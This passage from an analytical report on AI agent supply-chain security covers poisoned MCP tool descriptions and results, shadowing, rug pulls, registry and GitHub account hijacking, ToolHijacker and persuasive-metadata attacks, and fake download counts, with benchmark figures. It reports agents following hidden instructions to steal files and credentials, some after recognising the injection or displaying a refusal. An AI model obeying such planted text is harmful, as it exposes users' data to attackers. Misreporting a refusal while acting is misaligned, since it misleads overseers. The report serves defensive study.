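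At first, the link led to Google's documentation. AIR tested the skill with scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those that skills.sh uses. All of them examined the files AIR had submitted and rated the skill safe. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but a criminal could have used the same access to read files or enter a company's internal systems.

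AIR says the script reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, also attributes the number to AIR. The company counted the agents from the addresses it received, and nobody has independently confirmed the total. AIR also had a commercial interest, since it was about to launch a managed marketplace for skills and advertised it at the end of the same report. There is stronger evidence for the method. Hoppe found the submission, the review and the skill on GitHub, where the file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR's report. According to The Hacker News, other researchers have independently shown that scanners overlook what is behind a skill's links, and real campaigns had been hiding malware there for months.

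The demonstration weakens Noma's argument that static files protect against rug pulls. A user who kept the reviewed copy of brand-landingpage without updating it would still have been exposed, because it contained the same link. Version pinning, which keeps a user on one approved release, would not have helped for the same reason.

Treating every change behind a link as suspicious is also hard, because such changes are common. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) examined 49 skills for drift, which happens when something a skill relies on changes and the skill doesn't. It confirmed drift in 22, including one skill that cited a documentation page that had moved and another that cited a page that no longer existed. The paper's detector, SkillGuard, flagged only 14 skills, so it missed at least eight of the 22. A company that ignored such changes would miss an attack like AIR's, but blocking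 every skill they affect would remove a large share of its honest skills.

An honest MCP server can also pass on harmful text written by someone else. Context7, a server run by Upstash, gives AI coding assistants current documentation for software libraries. It has about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million npm downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Its "Custom Rules" feature let each library's maintainers add instructions for AI assistants. Noma's researchers found that Context7 delivered these instructions without removing anything dangerous, a flaw they named ContextCrush.

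An attacker who controls a library's entry on Context7 could add malicious rules to it. When a developer later asks her coding assistant for help with that library, the assistant requests the documentation from Context7 and receives the rules in the same reply. According to Help Net Security, the hidden instructions make the assistant read files on the developer's computer and copy their contents into a GitHub issue, a kind of discussion post, that the attacker controls. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), also describes the theft of credentials.

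In this example, the assistant receives the attacker's text through a source that the developer approved long ago for a different purpose, and the attacker can rewrite that text whenever he likes. The developer was not careless. She installed a well-known server from its real publisher, Upstash, and neither Upstash nor anyone else has altered its listing or code.

Infosecurity Magazine calls the ContextCrush flaw critical, while VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. VulnCheck records no harm to Context7 itself but potentially high harm to connected systems. That explains some of the difference, because an agent's user is mostly worried about those systems. Help Net Security lists ContextCrush among attack patterns "seen in the wild", but its example names no victim and Noma found the flaw through research, so it is better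 counted as a demonstrated weakness than as an incident.

### An outsider takes over an honest publisher

Sometimes a third party gains the ability to change what users receive, even though the listing and its publisher are honest. In mid-2025, Li and Gao looked for ways this could happen in the four linking registries they studied: mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP.

The most direct way to turn a trusted listing malicious is to use a leaked password or token. On mcp.so, publishers can display an example configuration for their server. The site offered a template meant for one server, which needs a GitHub access token. Some publishers misunderstood the template and pasted in their own tokens, even though their servers were unrelated to that one. Since those publishers also kept their code on GitHub, anyone who read the page could have used the token to change the code. Li and Gao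 searched 5,659 configurations and found nine GitHub tokens. They tested each with one harmless request, and five still worked.

The researchers reported the leaks to mcp.so and received no reply. When they collected the data again later, they found only one token, which had expired. Five valid tokens among more than 5,000 configurations is a low rate, but an attacker would need only one if it belonged to the publisher of a server with many users.

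Attackers can also exploit listings that point to deleted GitHub accounts. GitHub lets others register a deleted account's name after 90 days, and a registry that has not removed the listing will still link to the old address. An attacker who registers the name can create a project at that address and put anything in it, and the registry will present it as the original publisher's work. Li and Gao checked whether the GitHub accounts behind 1,379 broken links still existed and found 212 listings that pointed to deleted accounts, including 111 on mcp.so and 95 on MCP Market.

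The links in these cases were already broken, so a careful user might have been suspicious. Links to renamed accounts are more deceptive because they still work. When a publisher renames her account, GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one. Anyone can then take the old name. If an attacker registers it and creates a project with the same name as the server, GitHub ends the redirection, and the registry's link leads to the attacker's project. Li and Gao call this redirection hijacking and found 304 listings vulnerable to it, 155 of them on MCP Store. The registry's page would not change during such an attack, and the publisher might not notice, since her project would still be there under her new name.

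In 139 of the 304 cases, the publisher had resubmitted the server under the new account name. The registry then had two entries for the same server, and a user could easily choose the old one, which an attacker could take over.

Together, the 212 and the 304 make up about 1% of the 52,539 servers listed in the four registries. Some of the 212 may not have been available yet, because Li and Gao did not register any of the names, and GitHub's reply that an account does not exist doesn't indicate whether the 90 days have passed. More importantly, an attacker could have used these openings, but Li and Gao do not report that anyone did.

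Checking account ownership only when a listing is first published would not prevent these attacks. The official MCP Registry requires publishers to prove that they control the account that appears in a server's name, but someone who has taken over an abandoned account name would pass that check. To detect the change, a registry would have to recheck its links periodically and record something more permanent about an account than its name.

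Outsiders have altered an honest publisher's product. According to Help Net Security, an attacker hijacked the code editor extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, through a pull request (a proposed change to a project on GitHub). The attacker gave the assistant instructions to wipe the user's files and cloud resources.

### An intruder breaks into the platform

Smithery lists MCP servers and hosts many of them. A publisher submits a GitHub project, and Smithery runs the code as a server that customers reach over the internet. Customers don't have to run the server themselves, but the hosted servers and the credentials customers send to them are all in one place.

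In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found a flaw, known as path traversal, in the way Smithery built these servers. Each project includes a configuration file that names the folder the build should use. That folder should be inside the project, but Smithery accepted any location, even elsewhere on its build machine. The researchers submitted a test server whose configuration named a folder outside the project. It turned out to be the home folder of the account that ran the builds, and they used a second build to copy a file containing a credential from it.

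The credential belonged to Smithery's account at Fly.io, the cloud company that hosted its servers. The build machine needed it only to store finished servers, but Fly.io uses the same type of credential for storage and for controlling machines, and this one allowed both. With it, the researchers could see 3,243 apps, most of them MCP servers that Smithery hosted for its publishers and some of them parts of Smithery's own service. The researchers confirmed that they could run commands with full administrator rights on a hosted server. They also recorded the traffic arriving at one and found a key that a client had sent for Brave, a search service.

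An attacker could have done the same with the other servers and collected keys from thousands of customers. GitGuardian adds that an attacker could have changed the servers' responses to send malicious instructions to customers' agents. The publishers would have made no mistake, and their listings would have looked the same. Staying on an approved version would not have protected customers, because the servers ran on Smithery's machines.

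The researchers discovered the flaw on 10 June and reported it on 13 June, once they had worked out the full attack. Smithery acknowledged the report that day, replaced the credential and deployed a partial fix on 14 June, and completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account in October. Both GitGuardian and French (2025), in *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers*, say there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because neither explains which records were checked or how long the flaw had existed before June.

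Smithery could cut off access to its own account by replacing one credential, but if an attacker had already copied customers' keys, each customer would have had to learn of the risk and then replace their own. GitGuardian found that most MCP servers use fixed, long-lived keys, although the protocol's documentation recommends OAuth, a standard that lets a user grant limited access without handing over a permanent key. OAuth would reduce the damage from such a breach if the operator set it up properly, but it would not prevent one. In a separate attack in 2025, intruders obtained the OAuth credentials that the software company Salesloft stored for its customers and used them to reach hundreds of companies.

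## How tool descriptions redirect an agent

A tool's description is both documentation for developers and input to the model. An attacker who controls a tool's listing can therefore harm the people who install the tool without writing any malicious code.

*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu et al., 2025) contrasts tool descriptions with ordinary software, where a defender can check a program's signature, compare its fingerprint or run it in a sandbox. A defender can use a signature to verify who wrote a description, but not to predict what a model will do after reading it.

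*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) identifies three points at which a server's text reaches the model. The model reads the tool description when it plans, the parameter descriptions when it fills in the parameters, and the result when it decides what to do next. Sellers can also word descriptions so that agents choose their tools, and attackers can hide instructions in agent cards.

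### Four ways to redirect an agent

The simplest attack is a poisoned description, as in the earlier example of a calculator whose description contains instructions for the model to read a private file and pass its contents to the calculator. The host's own file tool reads the file, so the calculator's code only has to accept the input.

The wording of a hidden instruction can affect how often it works. In *MCPTox*, a benchmark for tool poisoning, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) recommend including a condition that triggers the action, the harmful action itself and a plausible reason for it. They also took attack texts from an older benchmark, which contained only the action, and put them in tool descriptions. Against one small model, Qwen3-8b with its reasoning mode on, those texts worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for the descriptions written for *MCPTox*. The researchers suggest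 that a bare command gets lost among many other descriptions, whereas the same command in a tool's result is the latest thing the model has read.

An attacker can poison a tool's result and leave its description clean, so someone who reviewed the description would find nothing wrong. For example, a translation tool could fail on purpose and return an error message that lists the user's recent emails as required context. To fix the error, the model would collect the emails and call the tool again. Li and Gao point out that the hosts they tested did not show these messages to the user.

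In shadowing, one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool. A calendar tool's description might include a claim that company policy requires all outgoing email to go to a certain archive address. When the user asks the agent to write to a colleague, the model calls the genuine email tool with that address as the recipient. The calendar tool never runs, so a record of tool calls would show only the call to the email tool.

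Name confusion can cause a client to run the wrong tool even when the model chooses the right one. Two servers may each offer a tool called "send_email". Cursor prefixed each tool's name with its server's name so that the model could tell them apart, but Li and Gao found that Cursor ignored the prefix when it made the call. It always ran the tool from whichever server came first in the configuration file. An attacker would therefore need their server to be listed before the genuine one. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour but classified it as a functional issue.

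Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *MCPGuard*, for instance, uses "shadowing" for duplicate names as well as for rules about other tools.

### Tests on four hosts

Li and Gao installed Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline and connected them to test servers on their own machines. They used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in each host except Claude Desktop, which supported only Claude Sonnet 4. This gave ten pairs of host and model.

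For tool poisoning, they tried to make each pair do three things: misuse the host's built-in tools, for example to read a private file; reveal the host's standing instructions, tool list and conversation; and misuse a tool from an MCP server. They tried each attack five times with a poisoned tool description and five with a poisoned error message.

Success rates for individual combinations ranged from 0% to 100%. Overall, the poisoned descriptions worked in 113 of 150 runs and the error messages in 132. Attacks on built-in tools succeeded more often than attacks on tools from servers, which suggests that the models were more cautious about server tools.

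Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the poisoned descriptions in 44 of 45 runs, while GPT-4o did so in 18 of 45. Gemini followed the instructions even though its displayed reasoning showed it could recognise them as abnormal.

Shadowing also worked in most of the settings tested in Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop was the only host that checked the parameters of a call. It sometimes blocked the attack, but at other times it displayed a refusal and made the call anyway. All the hosts except Cline showed only a short summary of each call by default, so a user would see that her email had been sent but not who received it.

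Five runs are too few to measure how often an attack works. Each run changes the measured success rate by 20 percentage points, and an attack with a true success rate of 60% would succeed in all five runs in about one of every 13 such experiments. Li and Gao therefore claim only that the attacks are feasible.

Their success rates also don't measure how many real listings contain such text. When Li and Gao searched the four linking registries for suspicious descriptions, they found only 18 servers, most of them published as demonstrations. Five had apparently honest descriptions with instructions for the model to call another tool by name, which could go wrong in a host with Cursor's flaw. The search relied on particular words and labels, so it could have missed subtler attacks.

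### The MCPTox benchmark

MCPTox tests many more attacks than Li and Gao did. Its researchers took 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers and wrote poisoned tools to go with them. In each test, a model received a server's genuine tools, one poisoned tool and a harmless request from a user. An attack succeeded if the model called a genuine tool to carry out the attacker's instruction. The researchers scored the call that the model produced, so their results show whether it complied and do not establish that any data would have reached an attacker. (The paper gives the number of test cases as 1,348, but its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497.)

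Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. The most effective attacks changed a parameter in a call to a genuine tool, as shadowing does, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. These attacks may be harder for a model to notice because it still calls the tool the user would expect.

Models hardly ever refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself, which could also be dangerous.

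More capable models were often more vulnerable. For Qwen3-8b, turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), another benchmark of poisoned descriptions, found a similar pattern, with the five most capable models executing the attack in over 89% of cases. The attack failed on some weaker models only because they could not follow multi-step instructions, so a low success rate did not always mean that a model had recognised the attack.

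In the same benchmark, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded nearly 100% of the time, although it was the most resistant model in Li and Gao's tests. The success rate evidently depends on the wording of the attack and the software around the model, as well as on the model itself.

### What changed with newer models

Shaikh and Montaruli tested 18 models between 22 and 24 July 2026. They connected each model through 11 frameworks (code libraries for building agents) and through OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. With 45 attack scenarios, this gave 9,720 combinations. They let the agents run the tools, which the MCPTox researchers did not. They planted a secret in a file and set up a server to receive anything the agents sent.

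Overall, 22.9% of the valid tests succeeded, but the rates for individual models were far apart:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The secret reached the researchers' server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful tests. But in about half of the successful tests, the agent called a dummy tool that could not send anything, so a real attacker would probably have obtained data more often.

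The worst rates in the two benchmarks, 72.8% and later 49.7%, are not comparable enough to show a decline. DeepSeek-R1 appears in both, with a success rate of 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the July test. The tests must differ in ways that greatly affect the results, and perhaps the model versions differed too.

Comparisons within the July test are more reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 was much more resistant than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. The most capable models are therefore no longer necessarily the easiest to attack. But newer models are not always safer, since attacks succeeded twice as often against Mistral Large 3 as against Mistral Large 2. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway.

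The low rates may also make the best models look better than they are. The scenarios came from published techniques, which could have appeared in the models' training data, and the researchers did not adapt them to each model.

Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *COPEX*, give a less encouraging picture. They tested nine models inside the same agent software and ran each type of attack 15 times per model. Four of their attack types are close to the cases described here:

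| Attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description causes an unnecessary call to another tool | 40% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| A description changes the user's parameters | 0% | 67% | 100% | 93% |
| A result contains malicious content | 20% | 47% | 100% | 100% |
| A lookalike tool imitates a genuine one | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

These rates are higher partly because the tests count different things. An unnecessary call may do no harm, whereas Shaikh and Montaruli looked for attempts to reach the secret or the attacker's server. In COPEX, a language model also judged whether the attack had succeeded for 15 of the 25 attack types. Birhan and colleagues report a success rate of only 0.7% for "tool shadowing", but they use the term for a server that registers tools to hide legitimate ones. Changing the user's parameters is closer to what Li and Gao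 call shadowing, and it still works very well against some recent models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that tested agents against poisoned results. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and in 8.5% of about 19,600 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They still made Claude Opus 4.5 misbehave at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios. An attacker with a popular listing can reach thousands of agents, so a rate of 0.5% could still produce victims.

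### Microsoft's invoice example

On 30 June, Microsoft (2026) described how a poisoned tool description could leak a company's financial data. In the account, a finance team builds an agent to answer questions about suppliers' invoices. The agent can use the company's list of approved suppliers, its email and an outside service that checks bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves it, but nobody does a security review.

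Later, a developer updates the outside service. Its name and visible summary stay the same, but the description now contains instructions for the agent to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices, summarise them and add the summary to its next request. The description presents this as a requirement for detecting fraud. Unless the host requires new approval when a description changes, the agent starts using the new version immediately.

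An analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier. The agent looks up the invoices with her permissions and sends the summary to the service, which returns a believable answer and keeps the data. Each step looks normal by itself because the analyst is allowed to see the invoices, the company has approved the service, and the agent is supposed to send it requests. A security system that checks one action at a time might not raise an alarm. The combination is suspicious because a question about one supplier should not cause 30 invoices to leave the company.

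The Hacker News describes the example as an illustration, not a report of a named victim. Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against a growing range of company agents in 2026, but it does not give the number of cases or details of any affected organisation. The account is good evidence that the attack could fit into ordinary office work, but weak evidence of how often it happens. Microsoft also sells many of the security products it recommends in response.

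Its most useful recommendation is that companies treat a changed tool description like a change to the agent's own standing instructions and review it before it takes effect. This recommendation does not depend on those products.

### Who should fix it

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports of weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that "host-side review of tool calls" was the protection against rug pulls. LangChain, which makes a popular framework, said its library was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the MCP server, and that its AutoGen framework's documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. Deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, took a similar view but agreed to clarify its documentation.

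Microsoft's reply is consistent with its invoice example if the customer is responsible for deciding which servers to trust. But the customer in that example approved the server while it was harmless, and a framework that treats every approved server as trusted would pass on the poisoned update.

Model training has the strongest results against poisoned descriptions. In the July test, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Nine of the 12 set-ups had overall success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. The lower rates for Claude Opus 4.7 in COPEX suggest that training can also help with poisoned results and shadowing. It can't fix name confusion in Cursor, because the model had already chosen the right tool.

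*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools that websites offer to agents, found a similar limit. Three of five attacks that relied on wording became less effective against newer models, while two that exploited the protocol still succeeded 94% and 100% of the time. Relying on training is also risky because, according to Shaikh and Montaruli, no model provider guarantees resistance to prompt injection, and an update could make a model more vulnerable.

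One change to the protocol could reach every host. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls protocol changes the "most scalable intervention" and proposes mandatory input checks, authentication and secure connections. These would prevent many ordinary software flaws, but an authenticated server could still send a poisoned description over a secure connection.

Shaikh and Montaruli propose a label that distinguishes descriptions from instructions. If the server's author supplies the label, an attacker can mark an instruction as a description. They also propose recording each description's fingerprint and alerting the user to changes, which is more promising. This would catch the update in Microsoft's example, though not a poisoned result or a description that was malicious from the start. To address name confusion, the protocol could require every call to identify both the server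 and the tool, but the host would still have to comply.

The host can best address all four cases because it receives the user's request and runs every call. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) says that the protocol treats descriptions as "untrusted" and makes the host responsible for safeguards. But *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the specification does not require clients to validate what servers send, and that five of the seven clients tested had no static checks.

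Hosts can fix name confusion completely by running the exact tool that the model selected or by refusing duplicate names. The Pydantic AI framework already refuses duplicates, which blocked all 14 scenarios that reused a legitimate tool's name in the July test.

Poisoned text is harder for a host to stop. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that rejected only 20 of their 45 scenarios. Some of the other 25 put the attack in a tool's result, where a scan of descriptions can't find it. A host can scan results before the model reads them, but by then the tool has already run. When Birhan and colleagues scanned the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results, attacks that changed parameters still succeeded about as often as before, although the study had only five trials per model.

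To counter shadowing, a host could instead compare each tool call with the user's request, as MCPTox suggests. This check would be fairly easy if the user had typed the recipient's email address. If she had asked the agent to "email the supplier", the host would need its own trustworthy way to find the address, or would have to show her the full address and ask her to confirm it.

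## How rankings and tool selection are manipulated

A seller who wants an agent's data or a fee for each call needs the agent to choose their tool over others that do the same job. The seller may be a thief running a malicious server or a company seeking more customers for a working product. Once an agent has chosen a tool, it often accepts the results. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models plausible but wrong results from a web search, a code runner and a second AI agent. On average, the models adopted the wrong results more than a third of the time for each tool, and 68% of the time for web search.

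### The two steps of selection

An agent with access to many tools usually selects one in two steps. First, a search compares the user's request with the listings and returns a short list. Then the model reads the entries on that list and picks one. According to *ToolTweak* (2025), which presents an attack on this process, agents most commonly choose by the tools' metadata, which the seller writes. The chance that an agent selects a particular tool is:

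P(selected) = P(shortlisted) × P(chosen given shortlisted)

Suppose agents make 1,000 requests for currency conversion. An honest listing reaches the short list for 20% of them, and the model picks it in a quarter of those cases, so the seller wins 50 requests. The table shows what the seller could gain by rewriting the description. All the numbers are invented.

| Description | P(shortlisted) | P(chosen given shortlisted) | P(selected) | Requests won |
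|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 20% | 25% | 5% | 50 |
| Rewritten to match more searches | 80% | 25% | 20% | 200 |
| Rewritten to appeal to the model | 20% | 75% | 15% | 150 |
| Rewritten for both | 80% | 75% | 60% | 600 |

Because the factors multiply, a listing that appears in four times as many searches and is picked three times as often when it appears gets 12 times as many requests. This assumes that changing one factor doesn't affect the other. In practice, a listing that appears in more searches will sometimes appear where it fits badly, and the model may then pick it less often.

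Some hosts skip the search and show the model every installed tool. P(shortlisted) is then 1 for each tool, so whether a tool is used depends only on the model's choice.

### An attack on both steps

*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ToolHijacker, an attack that targets search and selection separately. The first part of the malicious tool description resembles likely user requests, so that the search ranks the tool highly. The second part leads the model to choose that tool over the others on the list.

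The search in these tests used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It compared the request's embedding with each description's and returned the five closest matches.

The attacker in this study cannot see the tool library, the search software, the model or the users' requests. He therefore builds an imitation of the system from five invented requests, some stand-in tools and a model he can use freely. In the simpler version of the attack, a language model writes variations of the persuasive part, tests them on the imitation and keeps the most successful. The other version adjusts the text piece by piece, using the internal calculations of open models.

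Shi and colleagues tested ToolHijacker on eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one library of 199 tools and another of 9,650. They used seven tasks for each library, with 100 wordings of each task. Average success rates ranged from 70% to 100%, depending on the model, the library and the version of the attack. Even in the larger library, a single malicious listing reached the short list at least 95% of the time. By comparison, a description that simply ordered GPT-4o to choose the tool worked 4% of the time in the smaller library and 27% in the larger one, largely because the search seldom returned it.

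For one task with GPT-4o, the researchers also tested each part of the description alone. These are the results for the simpler version, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Description | Shortlisted | Selected | Chosen when shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search part only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Persuasive part only | 65% | 63% | 97% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Used alone, the search part put the tool on every list, but the model almost always chose a legitimate tool instead. With only the persuasive part, the model nearly always chose the tool when it was listed, but the search left it out about a third of the time.

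The defences did little to stop ToolHijacker. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to follow the user's instructions and ignore any it finds in other text, but the attack still succeeded at least 87% of the time against both. A defence that checks whether a piece of text distracts the model from a simple known task missed every malicious description. Another measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and its best variant caught at most three of the seven malicious descriptions in any test. Seven is a small sample, but the failures make sense because these defences look for an instruction that doesn't belong, and ToolHijacker's descriptions read like descriptions of a tool for the task.

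### How wording and position sway the model

*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much ordinary sales language affects the second step. The researchers took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with one suitable tool, and gave the model two copies of that tool. The copies did exactly the same thing, but one had an edited description. Every pair was run in both orders so that neither copy gained from coming first.

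The table shows how many times more often each model correctly used the edited copy than the original.

| Added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to call the tool whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| A claim that it is the most effective tool for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| That claim and that instruction | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| A claim that its developers actively maintain it | 4.3 | 1.8 |
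| A claim that over 100,000 users trust it | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Examples of how to use it | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Several edits together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The claim and instruction together worked on all ten models in the wider test. On average, the models correctly used the edited copy in 82% of cases and the original in 7%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, never correctly used the original. The effect of other edits varied by model. Mentioning a famous company or person increased use by 9% to 44% with GPT-4.1 but by no more than 6% with Qwen2.5-7B.

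Position also affected which copy the models used. When both copies had the same description, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. A host that always lists tools in the same order therefore gives a large advantage to whichever comes first.

In *MPMA* (MCP preference manipulation attack), Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put one manipulated MCP server alongside five competitors with the same function and sent the agent ten requests. They repeated this for eight kinds of server and five models, all in Cline. When the tool's description began with a sentence calling it the best in the world, the agent chose it for every request in nearly all settings. Putting "best" in the tool's name also usually worked, although it sometimes failed with GPT-4o.

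Such boasts are easy to spot, so the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions in four advertising styles and then refine them to look less suspicious. The average success rate was 92% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 79% with DeepSeek-V3, 74% with Qwen3, 63% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22% with GPT-4o. False expert endorsements were the most effective style overall and succeeded in at least 95% of requests on every model except GPT-4o.

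Wang and colleagues compare these rates with a baseline of one in six, which assumes that a model chooses evenly among six similar servers. The strong position effect that Faghih and colleagues found makes this assumption doubtful. Many individual results are also exactly 0% or 100%, so a model often made the same choice for all ten requests, which together gave little more information than one. The large effects are still convincing, but GPT-4o's 22% can't be distinguished from no effect.

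Wang and colleagues also asked five language models to flag suspicious descriptions. The models flagged 37.5% of those with the blunt boast, 10% of the unedited ones and at most 5% of the refined advertisements. A registry that relied on these models would reject honest sellers more often than skilled manipulators.

The study also estimates, less reliably, that manipulation could divert about $248,000 a year among web search servers alone. Most of this comes from one server whose revenue the study puts at $310,250, but the inputs for that figure multiply to $31,025. Correcting the error cuts the estimate by about two-thirds. The inputs also include guesses, such as the share of users who pay.

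*Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a thief could use the same method. A language model writes a batch of malicious tools, and the researchers measure how often an agent picks each one. The model then bases the next batch on the tools picked most often and those that improved most on earlier versions. The finished metadata contains attractive claims but no hidden instructions, and words such as "comprehensive" were especially effective.

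The malicious tools asked for personal information as parameters. The researchers gave each agent a profile with 11 kinds of personal information and told it not to disclose them. They then measured how often the agents called the malicious tools in ten workplace scenarios:

| Model | Attacker knows the agent's field and tools | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 96% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 77% |
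| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81% | 23% |

The paper's headline range of 81% to 95% therefore applies only to attackers who know a lot about their target. But when an agent called a malicious tool, it almost always handed over the information. In the first column, the three open models also completed at least 97% of the users' tasks, so the users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

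Mo and colleagues tested two defences. Rewriting the user's request made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the manipulation was in the tool's metadata. Adding a warning to the agent's standing instructions reduced the attack success rate by up to 22 percentage points for uninformed attackers, but by less than seven points for informed ones. Informed attacks still succeeded 81% to 88% of the time when the tools were connected through MCP.

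All four experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not apply to current models. In the COPEX tests described earlier, tool descriptions still often caused newer models to make unnecessary calls. Those tests did not cover competition between sellers, but they suggest that models still respond to persuasive descriptions.

### How sellers inflate counts

People choosing from a registry look for signs that others have already tried a listing, such as installs, stars, reviews or a place on a trending list, and rarely read every description. The copied Paperclip skills, for example, were on a trending list the day they turned malicious.

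Researchers manipulated ClawHub's download counts at least twice in early 2026. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security researcher, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" on the registry, then named ClawdHub. He used a script to add 4,000 downloads to the skill's count, according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. The skill reached the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment, according to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot*. The skill did nothing worse than display a message telling users that he could have compromised them.

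In March, the security company Silverfort did much the same with a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars. ClawHub limited requests from each user or internet address, and counted only one download of a skill per user or address each hour. But its developers had accidentally given the public access to an internal counting function that skipped both checks. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes how the researchers requested more than 20,000 false downloads and moved the skill to the top of its category within minutes.

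Over the next six days, real users' agents ran the skill about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Each run sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain. The number of people affected is probably lower, since one person could run the skill many times. Silverfort sells security products and uses the report to promote its own plugin, but ClawHub's source code was public and its team fixed the flaw within 24 hours of Silverfort reporting it.

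Silverfort then asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. ClawHub scored each search result partly on its text and partly on its downloads, and the agent saw that score along with the name and summary. The agent chose Silverfort's skill and gave the high score as its reason. The false downloads had therefore improved both factors in the selection formula, by moving the skill up the search results and by giving the model a reason to pick it. This single demonstration doesn't show how often agents make that choice.

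Even without finding a flaw, an attacker can inflate a count by using many accounts or addresses (a Sybil attack). Under ClawHub's hourly rule, one address could add up to 24 downloads a day to a skill. A hundred addresses could add 2,400 a day and pass 20,000 in less than nine days, unless another check stopped them. The rule would slow the attack, but with enough time the skill could still reach the top of the rankings.

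Other signals have similar weaknesses. Someone can star a project without ever using it, and a language model can write hundreds of different reviews with little effort. A short burst of false installs may be enough to get a tool onto a trending list that rewards recent growth. Attackers can also use Sybil accounts to push competitors down, for example by misusing ClawHub's reporting system.

False popularity also attracts real users, who add genuine downloads. If a registry later removes the fake ones, the listing may still keep much of its position. A dishonest seller may therefore need to fake only the first few thousand downloads.

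### Where promotion becomes manipulation

A registry can't reasonably forbid sellers from explaining why a tool is good. Faghih and colleagues describe their findings both as a way for developers to promote tools and as a weakness that others can exploit. Wang and colleagues call this kind of promotional wording an attack even when the server does what it promises.

*MCP-38* views manipulation broadly, including filling a description with hundreds of search terms, adding words such as "recommended", "most secure" or "fastest", and matching a description closely to common requests. But an honest seller also matches common requests by describing a tool in the words its users would choose. Usage examples, which MCP's documentation recommends, also make a model more likely to select a tool, and they help it call the tool correctly.

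A better test is whether the text gives accurate information about the tool. "Converts 40 currencies" is promotion unless it is false, in which case it is fraud. An order to call the tool whenever possible contains no information about it, so a registry can ban such orders without evaluating the tool. "Most effective" is harder to classify because it could be an honest opinion or an empty boast. A registry could require evidence for such claims or remove them from the text that models read.

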